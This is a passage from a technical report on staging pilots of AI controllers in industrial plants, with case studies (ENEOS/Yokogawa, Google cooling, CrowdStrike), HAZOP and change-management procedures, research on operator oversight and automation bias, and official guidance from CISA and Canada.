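A model that works between 71 and 73 °C may behave differently between 70 and 74 °C, or with another syrup, so each extension should be treated as a small pilot. If a problem then appears on one tank, engineers have to find out whether the cause is in that tank, such as a dirty probe, or in the model. If the model is at fault, every tank should return to an earlier stage of control.

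### What a 30-day pilot can miss

Suppose an abnormal event, such as a pump stop, happens four times a year on average. A 30-day pilot can expect 4 × 30/365 = 0.33 of them. If the events occur at random, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−0.33) ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

| Length of pilot | Chance of missing an event that happens four times a year | Chance of missing an event that happens once a year |
|---|---|---|
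| 30 days | 72% | 92% |
| 90 days | 37% | 78% |
| 180 days | 14% | 61% |
| 1 year | 2% | 37% |

A pilot must run for nine months in the first case and three years in the second to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. Even one event may not be enough. A model that mishandles half of all pump stops still has an 85% chance of getting through 30 days without mishandling any. A short pilot can also miss whole seasons.

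Engineers can replay past plant records through the model and check its output at each pump stop, provided they kept those records out of its training data. Three years of records would contain about 12 stops. However, a replay can't show how the plant would have responded to the model's output.

Engineers can test the response to faults by injecting them. In shadow mode, they can feed the model a frozen temperature reading. In closed loop, with an operator standing by, they can unplug the gateway or briefly stop the pump at a safe temperature. They can stage four pump stops in an afternoon instead of waiting a year for them to happen. However, engineers can stage only the events they think of, and a planned stop with everyone watching may differ from an unplanned one at 3 a.m.

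Some events are too dangerous or expensive to stage, so they have to be simulated. *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook from Japan's economy ministry, describes the same problem during model development, when a short project can't collect enough training data on a fault that occurs about once a year. Companies in the casebook use process simulators and physical models to cover the missing conditions.

For everything else, the plant needs a longer trial. It makes sense to define its length by events as well as days, as in the plan for the tank, and to stage any listed event that hasn't happened by the end.

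### ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa

The best-documented pilot of a learned controller in a chemical plant took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a site that belonged to JSR until April 2022 and then to ENEOS Materials. One of the site's distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company chose a task that conventional control had not solved so that it wouldn't replace a controller that already worked well.

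The project with the automation company Yokogawa began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Engineers built a plant simulator in which a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP learned to control the column. 石油コンビナート等災害防止3省連絡会議's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), a summary from a liaison body of three Japanese ministries, describes the plan at that point. The model would only advise operators, its output would stay within a safe range, and engineers would test it on a year of real plant data.

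Before the engineers gave the model control, they used past data to check whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). They checked the same things on live data, along with product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Engineers sent the model back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

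The model set both valves itself for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The existing interlocks stayed active, and the plant had a planned response in case the AI failed. The companies report no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

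By the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure are compatible with an average of one failure every 280 hours. The trial also took place entirely in winter. The companies were therefore right to continue after a maintenance shutdown. The system ran for almost a year in total, and outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over that time. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023.

The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), this figure applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole column or plant. Control Global repeats the figure without that limit. None of the accounts gives the saving in tonnes, and the comparison with manual control doesn't show how much a better conventional controller might have saved.

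The accounts also disagree about which model ran. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the model could remain in use after the plant was changed during the shutdown. Its later case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the case study is right, the 35 days and the following year are evidence about two different models.

At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura said the system had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. Rule-based limits still constrain it, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control. Four years of uninterrupted running would be about 35,000 hours, enough to support a failure rate of no more than one in 12,000 hours if the model had never changed. That record is respectable for a controller with separate safety systems, but far too short for a safety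 function.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. The ministries' summary independently documents the plan, but it appeared before the trial. No outside party seems to have audited the steam savings or the failure record. The case is good evidence that a careful sequence of stages can work, but weaker evidence of how large the benefits are.

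Yokogawa has since taken the method to a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling the plant's acid gas removal, which uses a chemical called amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the companies introduced the agents in three phases. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less amine and steam, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

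### Data-centre cooling and car parts

Google also gave a model control of its data centre cooling in stages, although the model ran in the cloud rather than at the edge. In 2016 it introduced a system that recommended settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators found the recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out. The next version applied its settings directly, every five minutes. Both the cloud system and the local controls checked each action against safety limits, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

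Google kept the model within a narrow range at first and accepted smaller savings. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data.

These are company figures too. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40% saving reported for the 2016 system because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes this. Gamble and Gao describe neural networks that predict the effects of possible actions and a system that picks the best one, which sounds closer to model predictive control.

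Two other sites provide better evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, in which the AI saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. The *Survey* describes these as A/B tests, which compare the new controller with the existing one in live operation. That is fairer than comparing this year with last year, when the weather was different. A plant with one tank could do something similar by alternating the two controllers week by week. But the *Survey* notes that two experiments are not a lasting rollout.

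A pilot also needs to measure the right result. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely connecting prediction accuracy to actual energy savings. A pilot whose exit criterion is forecast accuracy likewise doesn't show whether the model saves energy.

A newer deployment runs on edge controllers in car-parts plants. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system from their employer, Liveline Technologies, that has been in production since 2023. It manages over 200 pairs of models, each consisting of a process simulator and a controller trained on that simulator. A retrained model replaces the current one only if it performs better on recorded production runs, and 78% do. A conventional PID controller runs in parallel and takes over if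 the model is unavailable or outputs an out-of-range setpoint.

The published cycle goes from recorded runs straight to deployment, with no shadow or advisory stage. One reason may be how often the models are replaced. Each product goes through 3.2 rounds of retraining a quarter, so at that pass rate a new version arrives about every five weeks, and a 30-day pilot would take up most of the time before the next one.

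The scoring formula also penalises controllers that depart from the settings operators normally use. When the company removed this penalty at one plant for six months, operators overrode 23% of the controllers, even though all of them had met the accuracy targets. That percentage is hard to interpret, because there were only 15 controllers and 23% of 15 is about three and a half. The penalty probably reduces overrides, but it also makes operators' acceptance a weaker sign of quality, because the formula favours controllers that imitate them.

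Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents and a process stability score 10% to 25% better than under PID. The figures come from internal dashboards and had no outside audit. The stability score measures how far the process stays from its limits. PID already averaged 3.05, which puts the nearest limit about nine standard deviations away, so further improvement would hardly change the number of rejects.

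### Programming assistants and robot models

A language model that writes control programs needs a different kind of staging, because one bad program can affect every later scan of the PLC. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, present an assistant with four levels of access:

1. At the advisory level, it only answers questions in text.
2. At the code level, it writes a program when the engineer asks for one.
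3. At the compile level, the engineer has a server check whether the program compiles.
4. At the deploy level, the engineer confirms that the program should go to the PLC.

These levels limit what the assistant can do without a person's decision, but unlike the stages of a pilot, they don't make its access depend on a record of good results. An engineer can go from a question to a running program in one sitting, and a program that compiles may still push the wrong part off a conveyor. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that checking whether a program works correctly takes hardware tests or expert review. They have demonstrated the assistant on one small machine that sorts coloured metal discs and have yet to evaluate it quantitatively. A plant could combine the two approaches by adding a simulator test between compiling and deploying.

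Robot foundation models are at an earlier stage. They are general models that can control different robots and learn new tasks with little extra training. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 of them against 149 criteria for industrial use. The best, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 criteria, for a score of 0.12, and the next four scored 0.11. About 76% of the models met at least one criterion for adaptability, but only 5% met one for real-time performance and 3% met one for safety and compliance.

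A language model made the 48,276 judgements from published papers. Its judgements matched a human expert's in 96.6% of 447 test cases, but marking every criterion as unmet would have matched in 93%. It also missed 23% of the criteria that the expert considered met, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. A paper that doesn't discuss safety gets no credit for it, even if the robot has good safeguards. The survey shows how little published evidence a factory could use to justify skipping stages with these models, but it doesn't measure how often the robots would fail.

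### Releasing an update in stages

Once a model runs on many devices, an update needs its own staged release. Engineers first install it on a few devices, called canaries, then on larger and larger groups, and stop if problems appear.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what can happen without this step, although it had nothing to do with AI. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update to its security software, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into repeated restarts, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. The damage took less than 80 minutes, since computers that came online after 05:27 were unaffected, according to a bulletin from the IT company Calian (2024).

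CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one part of the software supplying 20 input values to another that expected 21. The tests missed this because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. Several earlier updates worked in the field for the same reason. The July update was the first to check the 21st value, and the program crashed when it tried to read past the end of the list.

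Releasing the July update to 1% of the computers first could have limited the damage to about 80,000 of them. But a staged release of the earlier updates wouldn't have revealed the fault, because those updates didn't trigger it. A canary period for an industrial model will also miss a fault if the condition that triggers it, such as a cold delivery, doesn't occur during that period.

Withdrawing the bad file also didn't repair computers that were already stuck restarting. An edge device should therefore store the previous version locally and be able to return to it without relying on the new software.

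CrowdStrike has since added canary tests, begun releasing updates to successive groups with a waiting period after each, and given customers more control over when they receive updates. The company with 20 bottling lines might sensibly start with one line for a week, then add four more, then the other 15. The first five should include every type of camera and processor. If only one line has an unusual camera, five lines chosen at random will miss it 75% of the time.

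### The cost of caution

Every extra month of piloting delays the benefits of a good model. Suppose the tank's model saves €200 of steam a day and the company has 20 such tanks. Extending a 30-day pilot by 90 days delays savings of €360,000. If a type of event happens four times a year, the extension raises the chance of seeing at least one from 28% to 73%. If the worst realistic outcome is a €5 million loss of equipment, the extension pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 7.2 percentage points. Staging the event takes an afternoon and is usually much more cost-effective than extending the pilot.

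The calculation changes if people could be hurt, because steam savings can't make up for an injury. Delay can also be a safety risk, since a model that would reduce trips, or spare someone from entering a dangerous area, protects nobody while it is in shadow mode.

Some pilots go on indefinitely because nobody can show that they succeeded. In the Japanese casebook, JFE Steel reports that plants found it hard to apply to head office for new digital tools because they couldn't quantify the return. In response, the company relaxed its approval rules for such tools. Measuring steam use, rejects and operator workload before the pilot starts would address the problem more directly.

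Keeping a model in advisory mode indefinitely can also create too much work for operators. At Yokkaichi, adjustments every 15 minutes meant almost 100 a day, and Google's operators asked for automation because carrying out recommendations took too much work. A pilot should have a decision date on which the plant moves the model to the next stage, sends it back with a specific problem to fix, or removes it. Advisory mode can also be the intended final stage. If the tank's model recommends one change a week, an operator can enter it in a minute, and closed-loop control would add risk for almost no gain.

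## What domain experts decide, and how their oversight fails

At every stage of a pilot, someone has to judge whether the model's behaviour makes sense for that particular plant. Companies often say that a system has a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers three different jobs. Experts may shape the system before anyone uses it, approve its actions one at a time, or supervise it while it acts by itself, with the power to intervene.

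| Job | Example at the syrup tank | Knowledge it needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Setting the 70–74 °C range and choosing test cases | How the process can go wrong, and what the data leaves out | Process, control and safety engineers, long-serving operators and technicians |
| Approving | Accepting or rejecting a move to 73 °C | What is in the tank now, and what the maintenance crew is doing | Operator on shift |
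| Supervising | Returning the tank to 72 °C when the model misbehaves | What normal running looks like, and how to run the tank by hand | Operator and shift supervisor |

In a small plant one person may do all three jobs, but being good at one doesn't make someone good at another. The process engineer who chose the 74 °C limit may never have run the tank on a night shift, and the operator may not know what the limit protects. If nobody who knew the process helped choose the data and limits, the operator has to catch mistakes that should have been prevented before they reached the screen.

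People can use what they learn while supervising to improve the system. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of an operator who gets an alert to replace a pump and deliberately ignores it, with a spare ready, to test the prediction. She can also check past cases to see whether a higher alert threshold would still have caught the real failures. Ignoring the alert is a sensible test if a pump failure would interrupt production for only a few minutes, but it would be reckless at the syrup tank, where a stopped pump can cause overheating.

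### What experts know that the data leaves out

A plant's database records what happened but rarely why. It might show that a tank has run at anything from 68 to 76 °C over three years, but not that the quality department threw away the batch made at 76 °C, or that an operator accepted 68 °C only because a valve was leaking. Someone who was there can use both facts to set operating limits.

Experts also know about hazards and rare cases that left no useful data. After a pump stop, the cool reading at the temperature probe looks harmless in a log, but only someone who understands how syrup flows past the coil would recognise it as a warning of overheating. A technician who remembers a bad delivery from eight years ago may be able to describe it well enough for engineers to simulate it.

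Many models also learn from labels that experts supply, and labelling errors do more harm when defects are rare. Suppose an inspector labels 100,000 bottle caps, of which 100 are bad, and mistakes 0.5% of the good ones for bad. The training data then contains about 500 good caps labelled "bad", five times the number of caps that are actually bad. A second inspector can remove most of these errors by rechecking only the 600 or so caps labelled "bad", but this won't catch the bad caps that the first inspector missed.

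Some of this knowledge is already written down. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, tested language models that write programs for Mitsubishi Electric's PLCs, whose dialect is rare in public code. They gave each model 100 programming tasks, with and without relevant extracts from the manuals and a prompt containing the maker's rules. With this help, the share of programs that compiled rose from 38% to 73% for GPT-4.1 and from 56% to 87% for GPT-5. A small local model barely improved, from 23% to 25%, until the researchers also trained it on examples that had compiled. An engineer who knows the machine still has to decide whether a program that compiles does the right thing.

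Experts also set the acceptance criteria, the tests that a model's output has to pass. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models that advise industrial plants, recommends judging a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. A model might correctly work out that limescale is slowing the tank's heating but recommend an unacceptable action, such as adding more steam while a technician is working on the valve. The framework checks each action against a written profile of the plant, including its procedures, alarm rules and who may do what. A pass applies only to that action under that version of the profile, and it doesn't show that the profile is right.

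### One setpoint change through a HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting in which people who know a process look for ways it could depart from what its designers intended. The team usually includes a process engineer, a control engineer, an operator and a safety specialist. They take one part of the plant at a time and apply guidewords to it, such as "more", "late" and "other than". For each realistic deviation, they write down the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. If the safeguards are too weak, they assign an action to a named person.

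Suppose the team studies a single action, in which the model raises the tank's setpoint from 72 to 73 °C for half an hour when a cold delivery arrives.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | The model asks for 88 °C | A syrup missing from the training data | The PLC holds 74 °C, which spoils a syrup with a limit of 73 °C | Process engineer sets a range for each product |
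| Late | The model asks for 73 °C forty minutes after the delivery | A delayed laboratory result | The extra heat goes into syrup that doesn't need it | Control engineer gives each laboratory result an expiry time |
| Other than | The model chooses 73 °C for the wrong product | The gateway still has the previous product's code | A syrup that needs 70 °C runs three degrees too hot | PLC compares product codes, and the operator confirms each changeover |

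The existing limits deal with most of the "more" case. The late request is harder to catch, because the PLC's watchdog checks only that a result comes from a fresh temperature reading, and here the reading is fresh but the laboratory result is old. No numerical safeguard catches the wrong product, since 73 °C is within range, on time and far below the 95 °C trip. An operator who has seen a hurried changeover is probably the person in the room most likely to think of that case.

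A HAZOP suits learned models because the team can work out what the plant would do if the model output 88 °C without knowing why it would do so. But the team finds only the deviations that somebody in the room can imagine, and it usually considers them one at a time, so it might never discuss a cold delivery that coincides with a product change and a dirty probe.

### A retrained model through management of change

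Management of change is the formal review and sign-off that a plant requires before anyone alters equipment, control logic or procedures. Plants usually exempt like-for-like replacements, such as a new valve of the same type. A retrained model shouldn't be exempt, even if its average accuracy hasn't changed, because its individual decisions may be different.

Suppose the company retrains the tank's model on autumn data and wants to replace version 7 with version 8. The engineer responsible for the model writes a request that explains why version 7 is no longer good enough, which files have changed and how to switch back. Each reviewer then checks something different.

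| Who signs | What the signature means |
|---|---|
| Model engineer | The files, training data and test results are complete |
| Process engineer | The outputs suit the products and season ahead |
| Control engineer | The timing, the PLC's limits and the fallback still work |
| Safety engineer | The HAZOP still applies, and demands on the 95 °C trip shouldn't rise |
| Operations manager | Operators know what will change, and the plant accepts the remaining risk |

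Any of the five can stop the release by refusing to sign. Once version 8 is running, the operator on shift can stop it by returning the tank to the fixed setpoint of 72 °C, even if they signed nothing and without asking anyone. Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it, because a needless stop only wastes a little steam but a hasty restart could repeat the original fault. The process engineer and shift supervisor might both have to agree that they understand what went wrong. Where stopping the process is dangerous, the operator's button should hand control to the fallback controller and leave the power on.

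The review procedure fails when there are too many changes. A company with 200 models that retrains each of them three times a quarter would have 600 reviews, about nine every working day, and people would soon be signing without reading. One answer is to review the retraining procedure once and set fixed bounds on what retraining can change. A new version could then go ahead with only the model and process engineers' signatures if it uses the same inputs and output range and changes fewer than an agreed share of decisions on a test set. Anything outside those bounds would get the full review. Small changes add up, so each new version should be compared with the last fully reviewed version as well as the one it replaces.

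### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford's executives said the company had relied on AI without enough of its experts' knowledge. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product, and that it hadn't paid enough attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers, according to Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Such public admissions from large manufacturers are rare, but this one concerns vehicle design and quality, so it offers little evidence about process control.

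Ford brought in about 350 veteran engineers over three years. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that they train junior staff, run compulsory weekly design reviews and reprogram the AI tools that had worked badly. Nearly all of this is shaping, as defined above. Ford still uses AI, with more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, some of them ordinary smartphones, that check details such as hose and electrical connections and alert an operator before the part moves on.

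Many outlets misreported Ford's hiring. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) says that Ford had laid the engineers off for AI, and *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) says it "fired many of its engineers". According to Rosenholtz, the Bloomberg report behind much of the coverage said that only some of the 350 were former employees. Others came from suppliers, according to Rogelberg, and Ford's statement to Rosenholtz's outlet mentions "internal promotions or new talent". *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) contradicts its own headline by describing the group as rehired, newly hired or promoted. Stan also reports that experienced workers had left before they could pass on what they knew, which is different from Ford dismissing them to make room for AI. There seems to be no good evidence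 that Ford did that to all 350, and no public count of how many had worked there before.

The same confusion appears in the incident databases. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures*, a machine-written entry, states that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI. The software labelled seven of the eleven press reports as evidence of an AI incident and four as background, and it gave two Bloomberg reports opposite labels.

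Ford then ranked first among mass-market brands in JD Power's initial quality survey (2026), with 152 problems per 100 vehicles, but the ranking doesn't show that the veterans were the cause. According to Ford (2026), its score improved by 41 problems in a year. The industry average improved by 17, from 192 to 175, so Ford would have gained about that much just by keeping pace. Besides the veterans, Ford credits putting engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one leader, replacing about two thirds of the senior managers in those areas, involving suppliers earlier and overhauling its software testing. Its biggest gain was in infotainment, which it attributes to better software, so design reviews by veteran hardware engineers are unlikely to explain much of that gain.

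The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and recalls take longer to appear. The largest source of improvement across the industry was cupholders. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025 and still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, though its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, says these costs lag behind improvements in quality. A better test would compare defects in parts the veterans had reviewed with defects in similar parts they hadn't. The case is good evidence of what Ford's managers believe went wrong, but without such a comparison it is weak evidence of how much the veterans helped.

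### Why watching a good system is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic account of failing oversight, points out that designers automate what they can and leave people to do the rest and monitor the automation. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. When something does happen, the process is probably in an unusual state, and the person who has to take over is out of practice. Operators may therefore need more training as the automation improves.

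The chemical plant at Yokkaichi would be a good place to study this effect. Operators who joined after the model took over may rarely have adjusted the valves by hand, but they might have to run the column if the model stops. No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly plant operators lose such skills under a learned controller.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite signs that it is wrong, is better documented, although much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

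| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Advice that is wrong 30% of the time isn't typical of a deployed system. A plant model that errs once a month might cause more bias, because operators would have better reason to trust it.

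Other research is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, one of them apparently listed twice, and four that didn't. All four that didn't used domain experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that did used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the advice. The laboratory figures therefore probably overstate the problem for an operator who has to deal with the consequences of a mistake, although the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task.

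People also override AI advice that is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5%. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its correct advice, and because most of the advice was correct, about two thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice on only 64% of trials, whereas always following the AI would have been right on 75%. More detailed advice and explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Earlier studies cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) link both elaborate explanations and harder tasks to over-reliance.

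The 39% is the more worrying number for safety. If operators caught dangerous recommendations at that rate, 61% would get through, compared with 1% for an interlock that fails on one demand in a hundred. Trained operators may well do much better on their own plant, but a company that relies on this should measure how many they catch.

### A control-room experiment

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of AI support in a control room. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group had a basic alarm system. A second also had alarm prioritisation, which filters out less critical alarms, and a third had on-screen procedures as well. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover.

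Each participant dealt with three faults, two of which affected the pressure in a methanol tank. In the hardest, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

| What each group added | Two tank faults | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Little change | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) |
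| On-screen procedures | Faster response to one of the faults | No clear improvement |
| AI support | Faster reaction and recovery (p < 0.001) | No clear improvement |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the addition had no effect. Amazu and colleagues made more than 90 comparisons, so four or five would fall below 0.05 by luck. The benefit of prioritising alarms could be one of these, especially as the group without it adjusted the cooling more accurately. The evidence that the AI helped with the two tank faults is much stronger. It is less certain that the AI failed to help in the alarm flood, because with about 21 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

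Even so, the clear benefits came in the situations that were easier to handle without AI support, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on its advice in an emergency. The experiment compared working with and without the support, and didn't measure what people do when the support is wrong. Experiments that give working plant operators deliberately wrong AI advice seem to be very rare, partly because operators are hard to recruit. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* reports testing 23 male college students because licensed nuclear operators' shifts and training make it hard to get them into a laboratory.

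Alarm floods are hard to handle because operators can run out of time. Engineers often use the term when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to read and check, 20 alarms take up the whole ten minutes, leaving no time to fix anything.

The caramel cooker can go from its handover temperature to its limit in 5.5 seconds, so an operator who needs ten seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and press a button can't protect it. If the syrup tank warms by one degree a minute, the same operator has 21 minutes between 74 and 95 °C. Human supervision is a reasonable safeguard for the tank, but the cooker and the robot arm need automatic ones.

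### Giving operators a fair chance

The simplest improvement is to have fewer alarms. An alarm should mean that the operator needs to act, and model output that requires no action can go to a log. The cap inspection camera raises ten false alarms for every real one, so its output should never appear in the operator's alarm list.

Practice can slow the loss of skill. Operators might run the tank by hand for one quiet shift a month and rehearse emergencies on a simulator. The rehearsals should include bad advice from the AI. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, clinicians reviewed simulated patients with an AI tool that sometimes recommended unsafe treatment, and the researchers recorded whether they rejected it or asked a senior colleague for help. A plant could copy this design by hiding ten wrong recommendations among 200 on its training simulator. Even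 if an operator caught all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise and pool the results. Power grids, railways and air traffic control have open-source simulators for testing people and AI together, according to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, but most factories would have to adapt their own.

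Operators also need instruments that don't depend on the model or its sensors. If an operator checks the model's recommendation against a screen fed by the same temperature probe, the check can miss a faulty probe because the fault affects both. A separate gauge on the tank costs little and gives the operator an independent reading.

An operator's judgement can be independent too, if they decide before seeing the model's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgements improves accuracy. Suppose the operator and the model each misjudge 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 18% of decisions, which go to a third check, and both are wrong on only 1%. Judging separately takes time, so it suits decisions such as whether to release a batch much better than responses to alarms.

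Warnings may also help. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a simulated AI consistently gave the wrong answer for one type of sample. Some participants first read that such systems can be biased and make mistakes, while others read only that they can reduce human error. According to the paper, a warning makes people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Warnings are easy to add, but operators will probably stop noticing one that appears on every shift.

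None of this helps much if operators don't feel free to refuse. At Yokkaichi, some operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which suggests that they had a way to stop it but weren't sure they were allowed to. A plant can state in writing that operators may return the process to conventional control at any time, for any reason, and that nobody will count the lost production against them. Managers should look at how often operators use this power. If nobody has stopped the model in a year, it may have performed very well, or operators may have learned that they will be criticized for stopping it.

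### When experts are wrong or disagree

Experts make mistakes too. The most experienced radiologists misjudged almost 18% of mammograms even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Long experience may also come from conditions that no longer exist. The valve movements that worried the Yokkaichi operators apparently did no harm, so an operator who acted responsibly by stopping the model at the first strange movement might have been wrong.

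Disagreement between experts is useful if it stays visible. Suppose two inspectors separately label 500 borderline caps and disagree on 50. Choosing one inspector's labels, or taking a vote, would hide that nobody has precisely defined a bad cap. A leak test on those 50 would show which ones leak, and the inspectors could then write a better definition.

Some disputes have no such test. If the process engineer wants to widen the tank's range to 76 °C and the safety engineer objects, the plant should keep the existing limit until there is evidence for the new one. But the safety engineer should have to write down the reason. The 74 °C limit may have been set to protect a syrup that the plant stopped making years ago, and without a written reason, nobody will know that it is safe to change.

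## What standards, official guidance and law require

A plant's experts can't decide everything themselves, because some requirements come from outside the plant. Of laws, technical standards and government guidance, only laws are binding by themselves, and only on those they cover. A law can give a standard legal weight, however, and a customer can write one into a contract. If the syrup company's purchase order calls for a 95 °C trip that meets SIL 2 under IEC 61508, the supplier has to deliver one, even if no law names that standard. Guidance is voluntary, but after an accident a court or an insurer may ask why a company ignored it.

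### Government guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the source of the earlier examples for each Purdue level, is the most detailed official advice on AI in plants. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, mainly for owners of critical infrastructure. The guidance advises owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. If not, they should test the AI system on test equipment, then on more realistic hardware outside production, and only then in the plant. They should also set thresholds at which the process returns to control without AI. At the tank, one threshold might be two late results in an hour, after which the PLC goes back to 72 °C.

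The guidance reaches machine makers and model suppliers through their customers' contracts. CISA and its partners advise owners to demand details of any AI in a product, a list of its software components, and control over when AI features are on. A supplier should also tell customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A contract clause requiring this notice is worth negotiating for, because a company with one tank may never see a fault that has already appeared at the supplier's other customers.

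The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models are unreliable and tend to make up plausible but false information. A language model could still suggest deviations for a HAZOP team to discuss, because the team would make the decisions.

The main weakness of the guidance is that it gives no quantities. A system can move into production after "sufficient" testing, which could mean 300 trials or 3 million hours.

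The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July 2026 guidance is more specific about physical equipment. The centre advises owners to work out the worst outcome if the AI fails at each point where edge AI meets equipment or control, then confirm that a fallback exists that doesn't rely on the AI. If there is none, the owner should add an independent safeguard, such as an emergency stop or a spring-return valve. The centre also counts fixed if-then rules as edge AI, so an inventory that follows its advice would list the tank's 95 °C trip as well as its model.

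The centre suggests starting with one real device and four questions. For the tank's gateway, the answers might be as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the device decide by itself? | The setpoint, between 70 and 74 °C |
| What inputs influence the decision? | Temperature probe, product code, laboratory results |
| What happens if it fails or someone compromises it? | A spoiled batch, and possibly more demands on the trip |
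| What is the fallback? | A fixed setpoint of 72 °C in the PLC, and the separate trip at 95 °C |

This short exercise shows that the PLC's fixed setpoint relies on the same temperature probe as the model, so it doesn't help if the probe is wrong.

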